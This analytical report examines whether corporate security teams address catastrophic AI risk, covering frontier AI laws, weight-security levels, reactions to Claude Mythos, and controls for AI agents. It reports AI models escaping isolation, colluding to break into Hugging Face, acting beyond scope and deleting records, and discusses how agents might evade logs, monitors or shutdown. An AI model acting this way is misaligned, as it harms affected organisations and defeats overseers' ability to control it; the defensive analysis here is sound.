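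That result is weak evidence against the idea that learning causes concern. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading a short passage is also a much smaller intervention than taking a course in which participants build and then attack a model. The trainers' stories and Field's experiment could both be accurate.

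Opinion among AI researchers may also have moved since Field's survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Field's figures are therefore a poor guide to how many AI experts are sceptical today, though the relationship between familiarity and concern could still hold.

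Field's finding may not hold for security staff. Field's respondents knew a great deal about how AI works, and they often doubted that current methods could ever produce a superhuman scientist. A security analyst's doubts may have more to do with ten years of disappointing products. Security staff also have relevant experience that many AI researchers lack. Someone who has spent a weekend trying to remove an intruder from thousands of computers may question whether people can always turn a system off, even without knowing the term "instrumental convergence".

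An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could offer an AI safety course to a randomly chosen half of a group of security staff, then ask everyone six months later about their beliefs and their work. If the course changed their beliefs but not their work, it would show that they had doubted the catastrophic claims because they lacked knowledge, and that their jobs kept them from acting.

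## Do priorities change when duties or threats change?

If incentives explain why security teams pay little attention to catastrophic AI risk, teams with different incentives should have different priorities. Two groups allow a rough test of this. Security staff at frontier developers work for companies whose legal duties and published policies explicitly mention catastrophic risk. Security staff at ordinary companies have no such duties, but the threat to their employers changed abruptly in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

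Frontier developers and ordinary companies both behaved roughly as the incentive explanation predicts. The developers plan for catastrophic risk, and the companies responded to Mythos within months, mainly by preparing for faster attacks on themselves. Neither case is a clean test of that explanation, though, and legal compliance does not seem to have started the work in either.

### Three states define catastrophic risk

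In *California SB 53* (2025), the State of California defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
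- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The last item is loss of control. The threshold for harm is far below the million deaths in the Delphi study. A disaster that barely met it would kill about as many people as the crash of a small airliner.

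The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Among other things, they must explain how they protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. Large developers must also explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight.

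New York adopted the same definition in *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the State Senate bill that rewrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor has signed the final version, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly also used the definition in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The table draws mainly on a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

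| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
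| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York has already opened registration, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

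The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas a deployer that breaks its high-risk duties under the EU's AI Act can be fined up to 3% of its turnover. Operating in Illinois without the required registration costs $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A finance director who compared only the fines with the cost of good security might well choose to pay the fines.

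The laws could still affect security staff in other ways. All three forbid developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The case against SolarWinds' CISO was about what the company had told investors, so a CISO at a frontier developer now has a similar reason to be careful about what the company says about catastrophic risk. Illinois also protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the public. The Illinois law gives no equivalent protection to a bank's security analyst who is worried about misaligned AI.

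Under the reporting rules in all three states, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If spies copied a model but had not yet used it, the developer would apparently not have to report the theft to the state under these laws, even though a warning would be most useful at that point. A publicly traded developer might still have to tell its investors.

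A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

### Guarding the weights

Company policies specify what security staff should do in more detail than the laws do, especially to prevent the theft of model weights. In 2024, the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends levels for models with particular abilities.

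| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Models for which Google DeepMind recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | With extra measures, models that could contribute to severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Models that have substantially sped up AI progress |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Models that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost |
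| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | None |

Google DeepMind follows RAND's goals rather than its detailed list of measures. At "level 2+", the extra measures may include background checks, a team that looks for malicious insiders, round-the-clock incident response, and exercises that imitate well-funded attackers. A large bank's security team would find nearly all of this familiar, though less so checking training data for signs of tampering.

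The reasons for choosing a level are more unusual, because they depend on harm to society. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for models that could automate its research, because a thief might use one to quickly build far more powerful systems, possibly before anyone had a defence. It recommends only level 2+ for models that greatly help with cyberattacks, even though state hackers might want them, because defenders can adapt and stronger security would slow innovation. Business concerns therefore still affect the choice of level, even when the potential harm is catastrophic.

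Google DeepMind can also accept weaker security than it recommends if, for example, that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every developer did this, security could stay weak at all of them. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the extra protection against insiders but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

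Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a broader idea of catastrophic risk than the state laws do. It includes threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic covers SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. A security employee there could therefore meet every legal duty on catastrophic risk and still have work to do under the company's own policy.

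Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level 4 for models that could automate AI research, with controls that even a chief executive could not bypass. It also plans to log all of its critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". By contrast, the retailer in the earlier example could pass its audit even if nobody had opened its logs.

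Treating the model as a possible insider is probably the largest difference from ordinary security work. Google DeepMind points out that familiar safeguards against weight theft also help stop a model from copying itself out of the company, although RAND did not design its security levels for that purpose.

### Duty or conviction?

The legal duties can't have started this work. Anthropic introduced its safety policy in September 2023, two years before California enacted SB 53. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first proposed the idea, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published similar policies. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks.

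The laws mainly make it harder to drop the work quietly. In California, a large developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it still chooses its own thresholds, so it could comply with a weak framework. Illinois's auditors will judge whether a developer has followed the law and has adequate internal controls, not whether its models are safe. Latham & Watkins suggest that firms experienced in cybersecurity audits might do these audits too. If they do, frontier developers may end up with some of the same checklists as other companies.

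Beliefs about AI risk may have prompted this work if the law didn't. People who think AI could be catastrophic are more likely to found an AI safety team, write an AI safety policy or apply for a job protecting model weights. Security staff at frontier developers may therefore have differed from their counterparts at banks before anyone gave them a duty. A better test would follow people who move from a bank to a frontier developer and ask about their beliefs before and after the move. If they were already worried at the bank but did nothing about it, the new job would explain their change in priorities better than their beliefs would.

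Commercial interest could also explain why developers protect their models' weights. Weights are among their most valuable property, so developers would guard them even if they weren't worried about misaligned AI. In 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had escaped test environments or broken into other organisations' systems, and developers have since tightened containment. Any company would probably do the same after such an embarrassing accident, so this is weak evidence that developers are unusually concerned for humanity.

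Competition can limit what developers will promise. Anthropic committed in earlier versions of its policy to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for everyone, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Google DeepMind similarly says its recommended security levels would do little for society unless the whole industry adopted them.

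The argument may be correct, but economists would also expect it from a company that would bear the full cost of caution and receive only part of the benefit. Naming catastrophic risk in a policy puts it on the security team's task list, but competition still limits how much the company will spend on it. Here, people who say they believe in the danger still hold back for competitive reasons, which supports the incentive explanation better than the mere existence of the policies does.

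### Claude Mythos reaches the boardroom

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, which gave some large technology companies a chance to use it to find and fix flaws before criminals had comparable tools.

Tapestry Networks' *AI, Mythos, and the cybersecurity inflection point* (2026) describes discussions among directors and executives from companies in several countries. Participants agreed that Mythos was a turning point but disagreed about how much of the alarm was justified. One estimated that it was about 20% better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws, and dismissed a story that it had broken into a company's website within ten minutes of being directed to it. Mythos needed other software to do something like that, and it had safeguards against misuse. Another participant called it partly "the best marketing of the year".

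Some of this scepticism now looks mistaken, because OpenAI models broke into another AI company in July, at about the time Tapestry published its account. But the participants didn't need to settle the argument to act. One executive said that Mythos had caused a reaction that should have come six months earlier, and that some other model would have caused it if Mythos hadn't.

Participants worried most about how quickly attackers could exploit newly published flaws. Security teams usually wait for somebody to publish a flaw, check whether they have the affected software, and install a fix. One participant estimated that the time attackers needed to exploit a newly published flaw had fallen from about a day earlier in 2026 to about an hour. Monthly updates offer little protection against attacks that fast. Participants also worried about the free, publicly available code in almost all modern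 software. A large company may depend on 25,000 to 50,000 such components, but one participant thought a disciplined company could manage with about 5,000.

Much of the advice for directors was about accountability. One participant suggested that boards track whether the company fixes 95% of known flaws on time, keeps 95% of its safeguards working as intended, and contains every incident within 24 hours. Tapestry ends with a list of questions for boards. The first four are about software components, speed of response, the measures above, and suppliers. The fifth is what guardrails the company has for the new risks created by its own AI agents and coding tools. None of the questions is about whether the company's AI could harm anyone outside it.

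Frontier developers have a different emphasis, as the treatment of insiders shows. A Tapestry participant warned that AI could turn an ordinary dishonest employee into a skilled attacker who evades safeguards at the first attempt. This concern is serious and fairly new, but the insider is still a person, whereas Anthropic's policy also treats the AI itself as a possible culprit.

Some participants did think beyond their own companies. One wanted governments or developers to know who was running the most powerful models, because "they shouldn't just be wild and open to everybody". Others discussed Europe's dependence on American AI. Although their job is to look after a company, these participants were giving opinions about how society should govern AI. Those opinions concerned misuse and access more than loss of control. Tapestry doesn't name the speakers, and people who accept an invitation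 to discuss Mythos are probably more interested in AI than the average director.

Boards seem to have reacted without waiting for a regulator. In September, a New York regulator told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models could require them to update their risk assessments (Law360, *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*). Directors had already been discussing Mythos for months. The warning may have mattered more to companies that had done nothing, and it will give CISOs a legal reason to ask for money. But the order of events suggests that fear of losses created the priority and compliance then reinforced it.

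### What security staff thought of it

The security company CybaVerse polled 141 professionals at Infosecurity Europe, a trade show in London, in June 2026. Greenberg, in *9 in 10 Cyber Leader Think Mythos Will Increase Cyber Risk*, gives the main results:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI could increase my organisation's exposure to cyber risk | 87% |
| AI such as Mythos will greatly shorten the time attackers need to find and exploit flaws | 86% |
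| Criminals will eventually use an advanced AI platform as a weapon | 75% |
| I am not confident that my organisation has the resources or budget for the extra fixes | 68% |
| Hype about Mythos makes organisations focus too much on the number of flaws and too little on which ones matter | 60% |

The headline overstates the result, because the 87% agreed only that advanced AI "could" increase exposure, which is hard to deny. The respondents were security professionals at a trade show, not necessarily leaders, and CybaVerse sells help with the problem it asked about. Even with a random sample, the true figure behind the 60% could easily be anywhere from 52% to 68%.

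The 60% figure suggests that many security staff believed the threat was real but thought the response was clumsy. They were arguing about how to protect their organisations, and the published results don't cover AI systems that act on their own aims.

The response to Mythos is evidence against the idea that security staff are silent about catastrophic risk because they are tired of AI products. They took this large claim about AI seriously quite quickly, partly because they could check it. A company can run an AI model on its own software and see whether the flaws it reports are real. A claim that some future system will resist correction is much harder to check.

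The episode is less useful for telling whether security teams neglect catastrophic AI risk because they doubt it or because it falls outside their job. Telling these apart would have required a new threat that endangered society but not the company.

### New money, or old money moved?

Reports about security budgets differ. In August, Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* described many security leaders at major companies as having larger budgets and the board's support but being unable to choose among simulated attacks, tools for finding flaws, tests by hired hackers, and rewards for people who report flaws. In September, SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) reported that AI had become the leading driver of new security spending while total budgets had barely grown.

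Both could be true, because Axios was writing about large companies, and the experts it quoted work for firms that sell security products, so they mostly meet customers who are ready to spend. Other companies probably paid for AI-related work by spending less on something else. Many companies also set budgets once a year, so the full effect of a shock in April may not show until 2027. The CybaVerse respondents' doubts about resources fit better with the evidence of flatter budgets.

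If budgets are flat, Mythos may have made it harder for a security team to work on catastrophic risk, because a team that has to install fixes within hours has less time for anything else. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that companies should start with fundamentals such as detecting threats and responding to incidents. This is reasonable advice for an overloaded team, but it means the new attention to AI goes to the same kinds of work as before.

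Companies also slowed some of their own uses of AI. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* reports that 76% of organisations surveyed by the security company Aikido had stopped, restricted or rolled back AI projects in the past year. The share was 98% among teams that release software several times a day. ITPro attributes this to "safety and security concerns", but most of the article's detail is about AI-assisted programmers producing flaws faster than security staff can test for them. The 76% would also include a company that restricted one minor project. Still, the survey shows that companies will sometimes give up the benefits of AI when they expect to bear the harm themselves.

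### Are companies preparing for agents that disobey?

The best evidence against a narrow reading of all this concerns AI agents. Sherrod DeGrippo of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios that companies were struggling with questions about agents' permissions, identities and logs, and about who is accountable for them. Tapestry's fifth question for boards covers the same subject, and the Cloud Security Alliance's register for Mythos rates agents with broad access as a critical risk. ITPro reported that ServiceNow found 88% of British firms had an "agentic security incident" in the past year. But ServiceNow sells software for managing agents, and such an incident could be anything from a hijacked agent to one that deleted a file by mistake.

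Companies are planning for agents that do harm, but most of the plans seem to assume that the agent is mistaken or that an attacker has taken it over. One Tapestry participant, for example, asks a model to challenge its own findings and then runs seven other models alongside it. This should catch many ordinary errors, but it would work less well if the models shared a fault or cooperated against the person checking them. Axios describes OpenAI's models as having colluded in the July attack.

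Timing may explain part of this. CybaVerse ran its poll in June and Tapestry published in July, before most of the news about AI agents attacking companies unprompted. In August, Nicole Carignan of Darktrace told Axios that many security teams were still working out what counts as an AI risk. Some may have decided since then that disobedient agents count.

A company can also prepare for disobedience without meaning to. Suppose the retailer's database agent writes its own activity log. That log would help the security team trace an honest mistake, but an agent trying to hide something could leave it out. A log kept in a separate system that the agent can't alter would still be useful if a criminal hijacked the agent or if the agent itself tried to deceive its users. Security teams already protect logs this way against human intruders, so many could do the same for agents without a new theory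 of AI.

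## Should ordinary security teams do more about catastrophic AI risk?

Ordinary security teams should probably do a little more about catastrophic AI risk, mainly by keeping their own AI agents under control and telling others when those agents misbehave. Most of that work would also protect their employers. A retailer's security team that tried to prevent human extinction directly would almost certainly achieve nothing, and neglecting routine work to try would make its customers less safe.

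### The case for leaving it to others

The security team at a retailer that rents its AI models can decide what an agent can access, but it can't change how a developer trains a model or stop the developer from releasing a more dangerous one. Developers and governments can do these things, which is presumably why the Delphi panel held them mainly responsible.

The team also has unfinished work. Philippou and colleagues found that only 8% of organisations install critical fixes on critical systems within a week, while 28% take more than three months. Of the flaws that attackers are known to exploit, about a third are first exploited at or just after publication, so even a quick team can't prevent every break-in. But a fix already exists for the other two thirds. Faster patching would therefore prevent real break-ins, whereas nobody can point to a catastrophe that the team would prevent by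 spending the same hours on AI risk.

This argument assumes the obstacle is time, which isn't always true. When ENISA asked organisations for the main barrier to meeting NIS2's requirements, 27% named old systems or industrial equipment, and 20% named a lack of skilled staff. A hospital may be unable to restart a scanner's computer during the day however many analysts it employs, so if they spent an afternoon on AI agents, that wouldn't necessarily delay the fix. But workload and burnout were the most common difficulty in keeping security staff (28%), and extra duties could make that worse.

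Security teams also answer to their own organisations. A hospital's funders never agreed to pay for AI safety research, so the hospital has a good reason not to spend its security budget on studying how to train frontier models. But it should still prevent its own AI agent from damaging someone else's systems, because nobody is better placed to limit what that agent can do.

Developers and governments may be better placed to act and still not do it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contained a binding rule on halting an AI system or service. When a government fails to act, the danger grows, but the retailer has no more influence over it than before. The retailer could ask its trade association to lobby for better rules, which would take little effort and might do more good than anything its security team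 could build.

### Many companies, few models

The division of labour looks worse when thousands of companies make the same choice. Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1% chance per year that an AI agent will fail badly. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have such a failure in a typical year. If all 1,000 use the same model and a single fault causes every failure, most years have no failures, but about once a century all 1,000 companies fail together. Each company's own chance is 1% in both cases, so its risk register would look the same and would not show the extra danger of simultaneous failure, which is an externality.

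The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one widely used model could spread through health care, finance and education at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that agents built on a few similar models may share security flaws as well as ordinary errors.

Changing supplier may not help much, because even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that AI models' forecasting errors were correlated. But almost any forecaster will be wrong about a surprising event. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models can agree a lot just because some questions are harder than others, so how much of that agreement is suspicious depends on how much the researcher treats as normal. Forecasting errors are also weak evidence about whether two models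 share a security flaw or an unwanted aim.

If one retailer switched, only one company in a thousand would have changed its choice, and the rarer model might be worse. The retailer would do better to prepare to work without AI for a while. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Perez writes that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality, and that worldwide access to the public one didn't return until 1 July. That model had been available for only three days, so few companies could have depended on it. A similar order against a model that thousands of companies had used for a year would be far more disruptive. If those companies had fallbacks, a government would also find it easier to order the withdrawal of a dangerous model.

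Security teams can reduce shared weaknesses in their own work too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that similar models used to write, defend and test software will tend to miss the same flaws. It cites an older experiment in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. A team that uses one model to watch another should at least check whether the two are closely related.

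### Who notices first?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes fairly standard security work. The company's monitoring, which uses AI to sort through alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff then closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials, rebuilt affected machines and told the police. They knew an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose it was.

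Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were the source and that its security team had also noticed unusual activity internally. Hugging Face had therefore stopped an AI system that nobody had told to attack it, and it didn't need a theory of misaligned AI to do so.

Hugging Face employs AI specialists, though, and a retailer might not have done as well. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without a person's approval, but only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another survey, in which 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, though that could include trivial cases. Deployers evidently see many failures, but it is less clear that they could explain them.

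*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single organisation sees every sign of a problem. It also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. A retailer's warehouse staff may therefore notice a strange order before the security team does, so they need to know whom to tell.

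Deployers can also pressure developers when they buy AI. A contract could require the developer to disclose serious incidents and give notice before it changes a model. Philippou and colleagues found that 90% of organisations already have some controls on their suppliers, but that enforcement is difficult and many organisations depend on a few dominant providers. A small retailer will probably have to accept a frontier developer's standard terms. Governments, large banks and groups of smaller buyers have more bargaining power. ENISA's figures don't show whether any customer's contract has changed how a developer trains its models.

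### Translation, training and new jobs

Harriet Farlow of Mileva Security Labs thinks language keeps security and AI safety apart. She argues in *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* that security staff often take AI safety to mean "Terminator doom stuff", although many of them share its worries about loss of control and fragile systems. She proposes describing the dangers in terms that security staff already use.

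The best evidence that ordinary security teams can do more about catastrophic AI risk is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which came out eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident and was reviewed by hundreds of CISOs. It advises teams to treat every AI agent as a privileged insider with strict limits, and lists actions for the current week, month and quarter. It also warns that basic security hygiene alone won't stop autonomous agents. Many CISOs were evidently willing to engage with an unprompted attack by AI once they had an actual incident and a checklist to work from.

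Security teams may still be too slow. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 600 CISOs by the security company Trellix, in which detecting and responding to an agent incident took 15 hours on average. An intruder working as fast as the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take thousands of actions in that time.

Describing catastrophic AI risk in security terms can also leave out part of the risk. In *Securing the Frontier*, Stifel describes loss of control as the risk that an AI system diverges from its authorised constraints. A security team could work with that definition, because diverging from constraints resembles breaching company policy. But the definition wouldn't cover the retailer's accident, because the agent had permission to delete records. It also omits what AI safety researchers fear most, that people might be unable to correct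 the system afterwards.

The evidence for training is weaker, since it consists mostly of trainers' accounts of their own courses. Farlow favours free courses because staff otherwise need their employer's approval and money. Her suggestion is more credible because her company sells paid courses. A course could be worthwhile for a retailer if the staff who took it then removed permissions that the company's AI agents didn't need, even if none of them changed their minds about the risk of extinction.

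Some security staff could do more by changing jobs. *AI security*, an 80,000 Hours career guide for people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems, argues that many core problems in AI safety involve a security failure. It says experienced security staff could start quickly even if they know little about AI security, and that conventional security work with AI tools is useful but much less neglected. This is a reason for some people to leave a retailer's security team rather than for the team to change its work.

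Recruiting security staff into AI safety would draw from a profession that is already short of people. The EU lacked an estimated 299,000 cybersecurity professionals in 2024, so if 300 moved to AI safety, the shortage would grow by about 0.1%, though losing its best analyst would still harm a hospital. Clearer career routes address incentives more directly than translation or training does, because a new employer can make catastrophic risk part of the job. But there seem to be no good figures on how many security staff have made the move or what they achieved afterwards.

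### Does compliance build expertise or paperwork?

Farlow told UNSW BusinessThink that raising awareness of AI security wasn't a very good business model. Organisations were more willing to discuss privacy and regulation, and she has come to see compliance as a way to get them started on AI security. In her view, a new rule forces a company to find money, some of which pays for training, and the trained staff can later work on wider dangers. A company that lists its AI systems for an auditor can also use the list when it needs to switch one off.

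The first step of this argument has good support, since most organisations in ENISA's survey named compliance as a main reason for spending. The second step, from spending to expertise, has less. When asked what they wanted from future security spending, 47% chose new or better tools, 33% chose awareness and training across the organisation, and 31% chose investment in security staff. Only 24% planned to expand their security teams' capacity mainly by training existing staff. The last step, from expertise to wider safety, is mostly speculative, because people who learn to document a chatbot for an auditor may not gain skills that apply beyond that task.

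The usual objection is that companies will produce paperwork instead. In an opinion piece, *A live operational risk*, Wilson (2026) argues that AI governance exists on paper but is not enforced. A survey of 3,600 decision-makers, covered in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), provides some support for this. More than half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in approval and control. But people who admit to a gap are not completely misled by false assurance.

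False assurance would do more harm than useless paperwork, because a certificate might persuade a board to give an AI agent more access than it otherwise would. Perez describes a safeguard that went unused. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed a marked stop button without pressing it. The man died ten days later. An inspector who checked only whether the escalator had a stop button would have approved it.

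The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or an equivalent procedure. A regulator could make this rule more useful by requiring teams to rehearse stopping the system. Auditors would then ask when the team last stopped it, who gave the order and how long it took. Teams would still have to complete paperwork, but they would probably learn something in the process.

### Sharing the small failures

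If the same model made a strange deletion at each of 500 companies, each company would know of only one case unless they all reported to a shared database. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect them. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly covers harm that has already happened. The retailer may have to tell the privacy regulator about its deleted records, but that regulator is unlikely to study why the agent deleted them.

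*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for a system that takes reports from companies using AI as well as from developers, and cites existing American cybersecurity programmes as precedents. Security teams are already used to sharing information about threats. In ENISA's survey, 81% of organisations did so in some way, although at least half of those in several newly regulated sectors did not.

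A useful report describes the system that failed as well as the damage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends recording the exact version of the model and system, along with settings that would help investigators reproduce the failure. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) draws on 23 experts and proposes a preliminary reporting scheme for security incidents. It argues that reports should also cover an agent's autonomy and memory, the tasks it delegated and its interactions with other agents. Without naming any customers, the retailer could report that it had asked the agent to merge duplicates, that the agent had permission to delete, and whether the agent's own summary mentioned the deletions.

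The same experts warned that reports could leak confidential information and that attackers might target the reporting process. Anonymous reports would ease the first problem but make false reports harder to detect. The evidence for sharing also comes mainly from other industries, since AI incident reporting is too new to have much of a record. Even so, sharing incident reports looks like the best of these remedies for an ordinary security team, because a report takes little time and mostly benefits people outside the company.

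### Controls that serve both aims

Four ordinary controls would help with both the retailer's problems and some of the AI safety researchers'.

| Control | Benefit to the retailer | Benefit against misaligned AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of agents, with an owner for each | The team knows what to check when a supplier announces a flaw | The team can find every copy of a model that has started to misbehave | Employees may build agents without telling anyone |
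| Least privilege, meaning only the permissions a task needs | Mistakes and hijackings do less damage | An agent with bad aims can reach less | A capable agent may find a way around the limits |
| Logs that the agent can't alter | The team can trace what went wrong | Deception is easier to discover | Somebody has to read them |
| A rehearsed shutdown | The team can stop an incident early | People can interrupt the agent | Tasks may continue on other systems |

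The list of agents has to come first, because a team can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built inside sales and project software often run on an employee's credentials and bypass existing controls. If one of these agents deletes a file, the log may show only that the employee deleted it. Townsend (2026), in *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value*, describes security leaders already trying to restrain agents that have more access than they need.

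Shutting down the agent can take more than cancelling its password. Tasks that are already running may continue, and the agent may have scheduled others or handed work to a second agent. The team needs to find all of these and leave the database usable.

Perez studied 1,213 recorded AI incidents, with two AI models doing the first round of classification, and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Most of the rest were decisions by companies, regulators, courts or infrastructure providers. In 35 cases involving autonomous systems, a stop would have been possible but the means or authority was missing, and in 30 of these the missing part was technical. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots, so they are weak evidence that companies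 need better off switches for their software agents. The 80% figure is probably too high for AI failures in general, because people are less likely to report an incident that someone quietly stopped in time.

All four controls do little about the largest risks. They can't stop a developer from training a misaligned model, a spy from stealing its weights, a terrorist from using an open model to design a pathogen, or a government from using AI to replace officials who might refuse its orders.

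The retailer's controls could fail against a very capable agent even inside its own network. In the July test, OpenAI had isolated its models from the internet, but they got out by finding a previously unknown flaw. A retailer's defences are unlikely to be stronger than OpenAI's. Its controls are most useful against agents that are careless or only moderately capable, as most of the agents it uses probably are for now.
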